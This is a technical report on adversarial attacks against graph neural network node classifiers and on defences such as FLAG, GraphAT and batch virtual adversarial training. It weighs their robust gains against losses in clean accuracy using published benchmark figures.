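# Adversarial training, feature augmentation and robust aggregation as defences for graph neural networks, and what they cost in clean accuracy

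## Graph neural networks, attacks on nodes, and the two kinds of accuracy

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for linked data, such as papers that cite one another, accounts that follow one another, or customers and the people they send money to. It computes a vector for each node (the node's representation) from the features of the node and its neighbours, then uses that vector to classify the node. Using the neighbours often raises accuracy considerably, but it also means that an attacker who cannot alter a node directly can still change its predicted class by changing which nodes it is linked to. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fraudsters who evade a credit-scoring system by faking connections to several high-credit customers.

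Some defences train the network on altered features or edges, some rescale the vectors between layers, and some replace the averaging of neighbours with a rule whose result a few extreme neighbours cannot shift much. Any of these may make the network classify fewer nodes correctly on a graph that nobody has attacked. The size of that drop depends on the assumed attacker and on what the defended network is compared with.

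### One layer of message passing

In node classification, the input is a graph of $N$ nodes. An adjacency matrix $A$ records the links ($A_{ij}=1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge, 0 otherwise), and a feature matrix $X$ holds one row of features per node. In a citation network, a row of $X$ typically records which words occur in a paper, and the label is the paper's subject. A small share of the nodes are labelled, and the graph neural network predicts the labels of the rest.

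Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), on which most later work tries out its attacks and defences. One GCN layer computes, for node $i$,

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)\cup\{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\; h_j^{(l)} W^{(l)}\Big).$$

Here $h_i^{(0)}$ is the node's row of $X$, $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is its set of neighbours, $d_i$ is its degree (its number of links, counting one link to itself), $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of trainable weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function such as $\max(0,\cdot)$. The layer multiplies every neighbour's vector by the same matrix, adds the results with coefficients that shrink as degrees grow, and applies $\sigma$. The addition is the aggregation step, where nearly all failures under attack occur. Because the sum includes node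 $i$ itself, the GCN combines a node's own features with its neighbours' in the same step, while some other architectures keep them separate until later.

For the whole graph at once, let $\hat A$ be the adjacency matrix with self-links added and each entry divided by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. The usual two-layer GCN is then

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big),$$

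where each row of $Z$ holds one node's class probabilities. Two layers mean that a node's prediction depends on everything within two links of it and on nothing further away.

Kipf and Welling also ran the same network without $\hat A$, so that it classified each paper from its own words alone. Its accuracy on three citation networks (Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed) was 55.1%, 46.5% and 71.4%, against 81.5%, 70.3% and 79.0% for the GCN. A network that ignores edges is at one end of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. No change to the edges can affect its predictions, but its accuracy is about 26 points lower than the GCN's on Cora and less than 8 points lower on Pubmed.

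Three other architectures turn up constantly in the experiments.

- The graph attention network (GAT) replaces the fixed weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ with one that it computes from the representations of the two nodes.
- APPNP first runs an ordinary neural network on each node separately, then spreads the outputs over several links with fixed weights that come from personalised PageRank.
- GPRGNN does the same but learns the weights. Its output is $\mathrm{softmax}(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k \hat A^k H)$, where $H$ holds the per-node outputs and $\gamma_k$ sets how much the $k$-step neighbourhood counts.

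The last difference matters for defence. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that GCN and APPNP have a fixed filter, so training can do little to change how they pass messages, whereas a GPRGNN can learn to give a harmful neighbourhood less weight. With $\gamma_0=1$ and every other coefficient at zero, it becomes the network that ignores edges.

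### What the attacker may do

An attacker replaces the graph $G=(A,X)$ with an altered graph $G'=(A',X')$, chosen from a permitted set to raise the classifier's loss on the nodes under attack. Adversarial training includes this same maximisation of the loss in its training loop. Papers differ along four axes in which alterations they permit.

A white-box attacker knows everything, including the trained weights. A grey-box attacker knows the graph and the training labels but not the model. "Black-box" has no single meaning. Jin and colleagues use it for an attacker who has no training labels and can only query the model. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, use it for an attacker who has the graph and the training labels but not the target model, which is close to what Jin and colleagues would call grey-box. A result "under black-box attack" is therefore hard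 to interpret without checking which definition the paper uses.

In an evasion attack, the model trains on the clean graph, and the attacker then alters the graph on which it makes predictions. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the graph before the model trains on it. Poisoning tends to do somewhat more damage to undefended models. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) re-ran seven attacks in one framework. On average over three citation networks and four undefended models, a single change by the Nettack attack flipped 27.76% of the targets under evasion and 32.48% under poisoning.

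The attacker may add or delete edges, alter features, or inject new nodes and link them to existing ones. Zheng and colleagues consider injection the more realistic threat, because changing an existing node requires some authority over it, while opening a new account usually does not. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, which introduced Nettack, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) distinguish direct attacks, which alter the target, from influencer attacks, which alter only other nodes. On Cora, a retrained GCN classified 90% of the chosen targets correctly on the clean graph, 1% after a direct attack, and 67% after an influencer attack that worked only through five of each target's neighbours.

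**Budget.** Some limit has to apply, or the attacker could simply swap the graph for another. The plainest limit is a count $\Delta$ of changed entries:

$$\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}| + \sum_{u,i}|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}| \le \Delta.$$

Zügner and colleagues add two conditions meant to keep the changes unnoticeable: the degree distribution must still pass a statistical test against the original, and a node may gain only features that plausibly occur alongside the ones it has. For attacks on many nodes, the budget is more often a fraction $\varepsilon$. Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, set $\Delta=\lfloor\varepsilon\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}_t} d_v/2\rfloor$, where $\mathcal{V}_t$ is the set of target nodes and $d_v$ their degrees, so $\varepsilon=0.25$ allows up to one change for every eight units of the targets' total degree. For injection attacks,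 Zheng and colleagues cap the number of injected nodes, the number of edges each may have, and the range in which their features must lie.

An attack budget of 5% of a graph's edges can be large compared with a single node's neighbourhood. On Cora-ML, a dataset related to Cora, Gosch and colleagues put 5% of the edges at 798 changes, while the average node has 5.68 neighbours. The 798 figure seems to count each link in both directions, since Zügner and colleagues give the dataset 7,981 edges, 5% of which is 399. On either count, an attacker could completely rewire many neighbourhoods, and the original labels might then no longer be correct. Gosch and colleagues therefore add a local budget that limits the changes around each node.

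### What the defender has already seen, and what the attack was built for

In transductive testing, the test nodes are in the graph during training, with their features and edges but without their labels, whereas in inductive testing the model first sees them after training. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed were traditionally used for transductive testing, and much of the robustness literature kept that set-up. It is poorly suited to evasion attacks, because a defender who has already seen the clean test nodes could in principle score perfectly by remembering the graph and ignoring any changes. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues, Gosch and colleagues, and Lee and Park test inductively, while Ngo and colleagues kept the transductive setting.

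The other distinction is between transfer attacks and adaptive attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the changes against a substitute model and then applies them to the real one. Nettack is designed to work this way. It removes the non-linearity from the GCN, which leaves $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat A^2XW)$, and trains this simpler surrogate on the clean graph. It then scores each permitted single change by how far it would push the target towards its most likely wrong class, makes the best one, and repeats until the budget runs out. The resulting graph also causes errors in models that the procedure never used. On Cora, it cut the share of correctly classified targets from 84% to 17% for the column network, which has a different architecture, and from 82% to 2% for DeepWalk, which does not use node features.

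In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and computes the attack against the defended model itself. This is the test that counts for judging a defence, because a transfer attack built on an undefended GCN targets that GCN's weak points, and a defended model may survive it just by having different ones. Zheng and colleagues, whose benchmark keeps attackers and defenders ignorant of each other, still cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which they take to mean that a defence should keep some of its strength when the attacker knows something about it. Ngo and colleagues excluded attacks tailored to each defence's core mechanism because, they argue, neither side knows the other's method in practice. That choice is defensible for a benchmark of practical risk, but it makes their figures for defended models optimistic as estimates of the worst case.

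### One bad neighbour

In a simple example, a node has five neighbours, each with one numerical feature: 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0. The aggregation step takes their mean, 1.0, and the classifier assigns the node to the positive class because the mean is above zero. An attacker then injects one node with the feature −8 and links it to the target. The six values sum to −3.0, so the mean falls to −0.5 and the predicted class flips, even though the original neighbours have not changed.

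In general, if a node has $n$ neighbours with mean $\mu$, one extra neighbour with value $x$ moves the mean to

$$\frac{n\mu + x}{n+1},$$

which turns negative as soon as $x < -n\mu$. With five neighbours at 1.0 the attacker needs a value below −5. There is no limit to how far one neighbour can pull a mean, which is why injection budgets restrict the range of features. A sample configuration in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark confines them to between −0.9 and 0.9. Under that rule a single injected node could only bring the mean down to about 0.68, and the attacker would need six of them (5.0 − 5.4 is negative, 5.0 − 4.5 is not). Someone who can only add edges to existing nodes is in much the same position, and has to find enough real neighbours from the other class to outvote the genuine ones.

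The formula also shows why nodes with few neighbours are the easiest to attack. If a node has one neighbour at 1.0, adding a second with any value below −1 flips the sign of the mean, but if it has a hundred neighbours at 1.0, adding the node at −8 lowers the mean only to 0.91.

A GCN adds a second effect, because its weights $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ favour messages from low-degree neighbours. An injected node with a single edge has degree 2, counting its self-link, and its message weighs about seven times as much as that of a neighbour with degree 100. Attack algorithms exploit this without being programmed to. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the nodes successful attacks connect to their targets usually have a degree below the clean graph's average, belong to a different class from the target, and receive confident predictions.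 *Structack* (2021) uses low degree as a strategy for choosing nodes, and shows in theory and experiments that attacks are more effective when they concentrate on low-degree nodes.

In published experiments, how much a high degree protects a node depends on the attacker's budget. Zügner and colleagues let the attacker make two more changes than the target's degree, because well-connected nodes are harder to attack. This nearly removed the protection, and accuracy under attack was 0.3% for targets with one to five neighbours and 5% for those with a hundred or more. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018) used a budget of degree plus three on Cora and reports that low-degree nodes were easier to misclassify, but that its attack could also succeed on high-degree nodes, where simpler baselines never did. Ngo and colleagues allowed one to five changes regardless of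 degree, and attacks then changed the predictions for only 5% to 28% of high-degree targets in undefended models. They conclude that evaluations which ignore degree overstate the fragility of GNNs, and suggest that defences might work better if they protected low-degree nodes first instead of treating all nodes alike.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the price of a defence

Let $T$ be the set of test nodes, $y_v$ the true label of node $v$, and $f(G)_v$ the class that model $f$ assigns to $v$ on graph $G$. Clean accuracy is the share of correct predictions when nobody has touched the graph:

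$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{v\in T}\mathbf{1}\big[f(G)_v=y_v\big].$$

Robust accuracy is the same share on the worst graph in the permitted set $\mathcal{B}(G,\varepsilon)$:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{rob}}(f,\varepsilon)=\min_{G'\in\mathcal{B}(G,\varepsilon)}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{v\in T}\mathbf{1}\big[f(G')_v=y_v\big].$$

(For poisoning, $f$ is the model trained on $G'$.) Nobody can search all of $\mathcal{B}$ on a graph of realistic size, so experimenters run one or more attacks and report the accuracy that remains. This accuracy is an upper bound on the true minimum, because a stronger attack could lower it. Some papers instead report a misclassification rate, which is not simply one minus this accuracy. Ngo and colleagues, for instance, attack 50 nodes per run, all of which the model classified correctly before the attack, and choose most of them for extreme degree or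 extreme confidence.

For a defence $D$ that turns the base model $f$ into $f_D$, the clean cost and the robust gain are

$$C(D)=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(f_D),\qquad R(D,\varepsilon)=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{rob}}(f_D,\varepsilon)-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{rob}}(f,\varepsilon).$$

Both comparisons must use the same base model, trained in the same way apart from the defence. This sounds like a formality, but it can reverse a conclusion. Adversarial training for GNNs usually comes bundled with self-training, in which a first model labels the unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on those labels as well. Self-training changes both accuracies without any adversary. Lee and Park report all three versions of a GCN on Cora, each under an adaptive attack on the edges with $\varepsilon=0.25$ (the attack is PR-BCD, a gradient method that searches random blocks of possible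 edges):

| Training of the GCN | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.4 | 46.9 |
| Self-training | 82.5 | 52.7 |
| Self-training and adversarial training | 80.3 | 51.7 |

Compared with the self-trained GCN, which is the right control, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points and robust accuracy by 1.0 point. Scores vary by about one to two points between runs, so the one-point loss is not evidence that adversarial training did harm. Compared with the ordinary GCN, adversarial training raises robust accuracy by 4.8 points and clean accuracy by 0.9, but all of this apparent gain came from self-training.

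### The datasets

Five graphs recur in this report. The figures for the first three below come from Kipf and Welling, and those for the last two come from Ngo and colleagues. A graph is homophilic if linked nodes tend to share a label and heterophilic if they tend not to.

| Dataset | Kind | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Edges per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | citations, homophilic | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 2.0 |
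| Citeseer | citations, homophilic | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Pubmed | citations, homophilic | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 2.2 |
| ogbn-arxiv | citations, large | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 | 6.9 |
| Squirrel | Wikipedia pages, heterophilic | 5,201 | 217,073 | 5 | 41.7 |

Most of the evidence comes from the three sparsest graphs, which have many of the low-degree nodes that are easiest to flip. ogbn-arxiv represents working systems better, though it is still small by industrial standards, and many methods cannot handle it. Only three of the seven attacks that Ngo and colleagues tested finished on it within their 120-hour limit. Squirrel is heterophilic, meaning that a node's neighbours mostly belong to other classes, so a defence that deletes links between dissimilar nodes may delete the useful ones. In Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, a single change flipped more targets on the heterophilic graphs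 than on the homophilic ones (33.96% against 27.78%, averaged over all attacks and undefended models), but five changes flipped fewer (46.86% against 52.21%).

The same dataset name can refer to different versions of a graph. Lee and Park's Citeseer has 2,110 nodes and 3,668 edges, close to the largest connected piece of the graph that Zügner and colleagues used, while Ngo and colleagues list 3,327 nodes with the same 3,668 edges, apparently a mixture of two versions. Papers also split the data differently. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled nodes per class and tested on 1,000 nodes, while Ngo and colleagues trained on 10% of the nodes and tested on 80%. Clean accuracies on Citeseer can therefore differ by several points between papers, even without any defence.

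## Adversarial augmentation of node features: FLAG and related methods

Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the training loop. At each step, an inner search looks for a permitted change to the graph that raises the current model's loss, and an outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed graph. With $\mathcal{B}(G,\varepsilon)$ for the permitted graphs, as before, and $V_L$ for the labelled nodes, the objective is

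$$\min_\theta\;\max_{G'\in\mathcal{B}(G,\varepsilon)}\;\sum_{v\in V_L} L\big(f_\theta(G')_v,\,y_v\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ is a loss such as cross-entropy, and $f_\theta(G')_v$ now means the class probabilities for node $v$ instead of the class.

Methods differ mostly in what the inner search may change. Edges are awkward, because an edge either exists or does not, while a gradient only describes the effect of small continuous changes. Features are easier, since the network treats them as real numbers anyway. Feature methods therefore leave $A$ alone and add a matrix $\delta$ to $X$:

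$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; L\big(f_\theta(A,\,X+\delta),\,y\big).$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry of $\delta$, so no feature of any node may move by more than $\varepsilon$.

The standard way to approximate the inner maximum is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this case climbs:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(A,X+\delta_t),y)\big)\Big).$$

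Each step moves every entry of $\delta$ by the step size $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. For a small step $s$, the loss changes by roughly $\sum_k g_k s_k$, where $g$ is the gradient. If no entry of $s$ may exceed $\alpha$ in absolute value, this sum is largest when $s=\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, so the step uses only the sign of the gradient. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then clips each entry to $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$. With $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $\alpha=0.01$, an entry that moves from 0.015 to 0.025 is clipped to 0.02. After $M$ such steps, ordinary adversarial training updates the weights once, using only the final $\delta_M$.

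### FLAG step by step

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs*, adapted this procedure to large graphs to create FLAG (Free Large-scale Adversarial Augmentation on Graphs). They designed it to raise clean accuracy by reducing overfitting, and they report no experiments that attack the trained network. Other researchers have used FLAG as a defence, including in combination with other defences against injected nodes.

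One training step goes as follows.

1. Draw every entry of $\delta$ uniformly at random between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$.
2. Run the network on $X+\delta$ and backpropagate the loss, divided by $M$. This one backward pass gives both the gradient for the weights and the gradient for $\delta$.
3. Add the weight gradient to a running total, but do not touch the weights yet. Move each entry of $\delta$ by $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
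4. Repeat until $M$ perturbed copies of the features have contributed, then update the weights once with the total.

With learning rate $\tau$, the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\tau}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(A,X+\delta_t),y\big).$$

Kong and colleagues always use $M=3$. If the step size is 0.01, the first copy contains only random noise of at most 0.01 per entry, and each move raises that limit by 0.01, to 0.02 for the second copy and 0.03 for the third. The published code moves $\delta$ only twice, since a move after the last pass would go unused. An entry that starts at 0.004 and has a positive gradient both times takes the values 0.004, 0.014 and 0.024. If the gradient changes sign in between, the entry returns to 0.004. All three copies contribute to the weight update. Three PGD steps of the same size, starting from zero, would also reach 0.03, but only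 the last and largest perturbation would contribute. Kong and colleagues' plot of perturbation sizes on ogbn-arxiv shows a wide range for FLAG and a narrow one for PGD. They call this multi-scale augmentation and credit it with much of the benefit.

The word "free" comes from an earlier method for image classifiers, which also uses each backward pass twice but updates the weights after every pass. It therefore trains each new set of weights on a perturbation computed against the previous set, which is no longer quite the worst case for the new one. FLAG avoids this mismatch by keeping the weights fixed until all the passes are done.

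FLAG has no projection step and so no explicit $\varepsilon$, but it implicitly limits the perturbation to $M\alpha$. Image researchers have a conventional limit, typically 8/255 per pixel, below which people do not notice a change, but node features have no such threshold. Kong and colleagues also cite evidence that large perturbations help generalisation.

The step size can be larger for unlabelled nodes than for labelled ones, on the reasoning that a distant neighbour's features affect a node's prediction less than the node's own features do, and so can be changed more. For a GAT on ogbn-products (a network of Amazon products that customers buy together), the step is 0.005 for labelled nodes and 0.01 for unlabelled ones, which limits the total change in each feature to 0.015 and 0.03 respectively. For a GCN on ogbn-arxiv, the step is 0.001 for both. The benefit of unequal steps was clearer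 on ogbn-products, where 8% of the nodes have training labels, than on ogbn-arxiv, where 54% do.

### What FLAG did to clean accuracy

The main node-classification experiments use ogbn-arxiv and two other graphs from the same public benchmark, ogbn-products and ogbn-proteins. The ogbn-products graph has 2.4 million nodes in 47 categories. The ogbn-proteins graph links proteins by their biological associations, and the task is to predict whether a protein has each of 112 functions. The benchmark's metric for this task is ROC-AUC, the chance, in per cent, that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Besides GCN and GAT, Kong and colleagues trained GraphSAGE, which averages the neighbours' features but keeps the node's own separate, and DeeperGCN, which has many more layers.

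| Network | ogbn-products, accuracy | ogbn-arxiv, accuracy | ogbn-proteins, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | – | 71.74 → 72.04 | 72.51 → 71.71 |
| GraphSAGE | 78.70 → 79.36 | 71.49 → 72.19 | 77.68 → 76.57 |
| GAT | 79.45 → 81.76 | 73.65 → 73.71 | – |
| DeeperGCN | 80.98 → 81.93 | 71.92 → 72.14 | 85.80 → 85.96 |

In each cell, the left-hand figure is for the ordinary network and the right-hand figure is for the same network with FLAG. FLAG's results are means over ten runs, with standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.75 points. The GAT's gain of 2.31 points on ogbn-products is therefore reliable. On ogbn-arxiv, the GCN's gain of 0.30 is about one standard deviation, and the GAT's gain of 0.06 is negligible. On ogbn-proteins, the GCN lost 0.80 points and GraphSAGE lost 1.11, both more than the variation between runs. Most of the figures for the ordinary networks come from the benchmark's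 public leaderboard, whereas Kong and colleagues chose FLAG's step size separately for each network and dataset, which may slightly exaggerate the smaller gains.

FLAG also seems to improve accuracy beyond what other regularisers achieve. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the GAT's accuracy on ogbn-products from 75.67% to 79.45%, and FLAG added a further 2.31 points. With GraphSAGE, FLAG's effect depended on how the graph was divided into batches for training. It helped with two sampling methods but lowered accuracy from 78.97% to 78.60% with a third, which splits the graph into clusters.

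The evidence that multi-scale perturbation causes the gain is weaker. On the same GAT, PGD reached 80.96% and the original "free" method 79.42%, both below FLAG. But PGD and "free" training used eight steps and FLAG used three, so the number of steps could also explain the difference. A three-step PGD with the same step size would have separated the two explanations.

Three passes per update also slow training. When Kong and colleagues cut the number of epochs so that FLAG took 91 minutes, compared with 88 for ordinary training, it reached 80.64% accuracy, with about half the gain it achieved over the full number of epochs.

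### Do discrete features explain the gain?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on images but can raise it on graphs. Kong and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from the data rather than the architecture, because pixel values are close to continuous while node features are often discrete, such as zeros and ones marking which words a document contains. They offer three observations in support. First, FLAG also helped plain neural networks that ignore edges, raising accuracy from 61.06% to 62.41% on ogbn-products and from 55.50% to 56.02% on ogbn-arxiv, so the gain does not depend on message passing. Second, earlier work had found that adversarial training can help image classifiers on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly pure black and white. Third, on Cora, a one-step adversarial augmentation helped a GCN on the original word features but began to hurt it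 as they added more Gaussian noise to the features.

The Cora experiment is the most direct of the three, but noise both makes the features continuous and obscures some of the information that separates the classes. A network that already has little margin between classes may tolerate less further perturbation. Rotating the feature space would have been a cleaner test, because it turns zeros and ones into arbitrary real numbers without losing information.

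A bigger problem is that the benchmark's features are not discrete in the sense the conjecture requires. Kong and colleagues describe the features of ogbn-products as binary word lists, but according to the dataset descriptions in *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), they are word lists after dimensionality reduction. *Relational Graph Neural Network Design via Progressive Neural Architecture Search* (2021) specifies the method as principal component analysis to 100 dimensions. The resulting features are real numbers, as are those of ogbn-arxiv, which are averages of word embeddings. FLAG's largest gain in node classification thus came on continuous features, and so did both gains for plain networks. Even if the reduced vectors count as discrete because they come from a discrete set of word lists and lie far apart, the contrast with images weakens, since pixels also take only 256 values per channel.

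ogbn-proteins does not settle the matter either. It has no node features, so researchers construct them from the edges, each of which has eight confidence scores between 0 and 1. The GCN and GraphSAGE used the mean of these scores over a node's edges and lost accuracy under FLAG, while DeeperGCN used the sum and gained slightly. Both constructions are continuous. When Kong and colleagues gave DeeperGCN the means instead, even large perturbations hardly affected its results, so the way of building features clearly matters, but not along the line between discrete and continuous.

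Another possible explanation is the difference between training and test nodes, since adversarial augmentation may help a model cope with unfamiliar inputs. *Open Graph Benchmark* provides figures for a rough check. Replacing a random split with the official one lowers GraphSAGE's score by 9.7 points on ogbn-products, where the official split trains on the best-selling products, and a GCN's by 1.8 points on ogbn-arxiv, where it trains on older papers. That fits FLAG's larger gains on ogbn-products. But the official split also lowers GraphSAGE's score by 10.2 points on ogbn-proteins, where the test proteins come from other species, and FLAG made results worse there. FLAG's results do get worse as the share of labelled nodes rises, from 8% on ogbn-products to 54% on ogbn-arxiv and 65% on ogbn-proteins, but an unrelated quantity would match that order one time in six. Kong and colleagues name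 the lack of a theoretical justification as a limitation. The discrete-feature explanation may hold for Cora, but it does not account for their main results.

### Penalising disagreement with neighbours

FLAG needs labels for its loss, although the perturbations reach unlabelled neighbours too. On graphs such as Cora, where few nodes have labels, it makes sense to let the unlabelled nodes contribute as well. Feng, He and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Adversarial Training*, did so through the edges. Their method, GraphAT, looks for a small change $r_i$ to node $i$'s features that makes its prediction differ as much as possible from its neighbours' predictions:

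$$r_i=\arg\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}(i)} d\big(f_\theta(x_i+r,G),\,f_\theta(x_j,G)\big).$$

The function $d$ measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are, for example by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus $\beta$ times the same sum over all nodes. This trains the model to give linked nodes similar class probabilities even under the worst small change. Feng and colleagues compute one gradient $g$ and set $r_i=\varepsilon g/\|g\|$ instead of searching iteratively. They also sample only one to three neighbours per node to save time.

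GraphAT raised a GCN's clean accuracy from 69.3% to 73.4% on Citeseer, from 81.4% to 82.5% on Cora, and from 61.2% to 62.3% on NELL, a knowledge graph. GraphVAT adds virtual adversarial training (VAT), which penalises the distance between a node's predictions before and after a perturbation and so needs no label. It reached 73.7%, 82.6% and 64.7% on the same three datasets. The gain was largest, 5.45% on average, for nodes with one or two neighbours, whose predicted labels are also the easiest for attackers to flip.

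Unlike Kong and colleagues, Feng and colleagues measured accuracy under perturbation. Perturbing the features by 0.01 lowered the GCN's accuracy by 21.1% of its clean value on Citeseer and 6.6% on Cora, but lowered GraphAT's by only 4.1% and 1.6%. On Citeseer, this left the GCN with roughly 55% accuracy and GraphAT with roughly 70%. These perturbations were the same kind that GraphAT had trained on, and the edges were unchanged. Accuracy held up when the training perturbation size $\varepsilon$ was between 0.0001 and 0.01, and fell markedly above that.

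The penalty assumes homophily, so on a heterophilic graph it pushes the network towards wrong predictions. It may also make poisoning more effective. If an attacker adds a false edge before training, the false neighbour enters $\mathcal{N}(i)$, and the penalty pulls the target's prediction towards that neighbour's. Feng and colleagues did not test this.

### Batch virtual adversarial training

Applying VAT to a graph node by node has a technical flaw, which Deng, Dong and Zhu (2019), in *Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, set out to repair. For an ordinary classifier, VAT finds the perturbation

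$$r=\arg\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x,\hat\theta)\,\|\,p(y\mid x+r,\theta)\big)$$

and trains the network to change its output as little as possible under it ($\hat\theta$ is the current value of the weights). In a two-layer GCN, however, the perturbation for node $u$ alters the features of every node within two links of it. If the batch also contains $u$'s neighbours, their perturbations land on the same features and add up. The total can exceed $\varepsilon$, and it is no longer the worst case for any one of them.

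Deng and colleagues tried two remedies. The sampled version, S-BVAT, computes perturbations for only 100 nodes at a time, chosen far enough apart that the regions affecting them do not overlap (more than four links in a two-layer network). The optimised version, O-BVAT, treats the perturbations of all nodes as one matrix $R$ and takes ten steps to maximise the average divergence minus a penalty $\gamma\|R\|_F^2$ on the size of $R$. An epoch on Cora took 0.036 seconds for the plain GCN, 0.039 for S-BVAT and 0.106 for O-BVAT.

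| Training of the GCN | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 |
| Random perturbations | 82.3 | 71.4 | 79.2 |
| VAT | 82.8 | 73.0 | 79.5 |
| S-BVAT | 83.4 | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| O-BVAT | 83.6 | 74.0 | 79.9 |

The row for random perturbations is a control that FLAG's experiments lack. Random noise alone gave 0.8 of O-BVAT's 2.1-point gain on Cora and 1.1 of its 3.7-point gain on Citeseer, though the results with random noise varied by about two points between runs. Choosing the perturbation adversarially therefore appears to account for some, but not all, of the gain on these graphs.

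Both groups ran plain VAT on Cora with Kipf and Welling's split. Deng and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 81.5% to 82.8%, while Feng and colleagues report that it fell from 81.4% to 79.3%. This may be because Feng and colleagues switched dropout off to keep their adversarial training stable, while Deng and colleagues kept the GCN's original rate. Either way, a difference of one or two points between feature methods in separate papers is no larger than the difference between two implementations of the same method can be.

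Deng and colleagues did check that the trained networks changed their outputs less under virtual adversarial perturbations. They did not measure accuracy under attack.

### Perturbing the hidden layers

When the input features are categories, as with the atoms in a molecule, Kong and colleagues first map them to vectors and perturb those instead. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, take this further and add perturbations to the network's hidden representations at every layer. They call the method PerturbEmbedding and argue that it includes perturbing features, edges or weights as special cases. Leaving out the non-linearity, a first layer computes $H=AXW$, and

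$$\begin{aligned}
(A+\Delta_A)XW &= H+\Delta_A XW,\\
A(X+\Delta_X)W &= H+A\Delta_X W,\\
AX(W+\Delta_W) &= H+AX\Delta_W.
\end{aligned}$$

Each change thus amounts to adding some matrix $\Delta_H$ to $H$. But training only covers perturbations up to a chosen size, and these equations don't guarantee that the $\Delta_H$ for a changed edge stays below that size.

The experiments are also narrower than the description. On GCN and GAT, Yang and colleagues perturbed only the output of the first layer. They perturbed every hidden layer only on LINKX, a network that processes the features and the adjacency matrix separately before combining them. Their edge perturbation deletes edges but never adds them. They tested a random and an adversarial version of each kind of perturbation. In the adversarial version, a second network trained alongside the first generates the changes, instead of gradient steps.

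For the GCN with adversarial perturbations, clean accuracy came out as follows. Chameleon is a small heterophilic graph of Wikipedia pages, similar to Squirrel.

| What training perturbs | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.28 | 76.68 | 87.38 | 64.56 | 50.72 |
| Features | 87.73 | 78.11 | 88.35 | 68.16 | 53.68 |
| Edges | 87.44 | 78.02 | 87.74 | 66.45 | 53.20 |
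| Weights | 87.61 | 78.27 | 87.77 | 67.68 | 51.91 |
| Hidden representations | 87.81 | 78.63 | 87.90 | 68.51 | 56.52 |

On the citation graphs, the four kinds of perturbation are within about 0.6 points of one another, while the standard deviations over five runs are often above one point. Perturbing the hidden representations stands out only on Squirrel. Across three networks, seven graphs and both versions, it is best in 34 of 42 cases, though many of the margins are tiny.

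PerturbEmbedding did as well with random noise as with adversarial perturbations, scoring higher with noise in 11 of the 21 combinations of network and graph and with adversarial perturbations in the other 10. This result is less favourable to adversarial methods than Deng and colleagues' control, and it suggests that much of the gain in clean accuracy comes from adding any perturbation rather than from choosing the worst-case direction.

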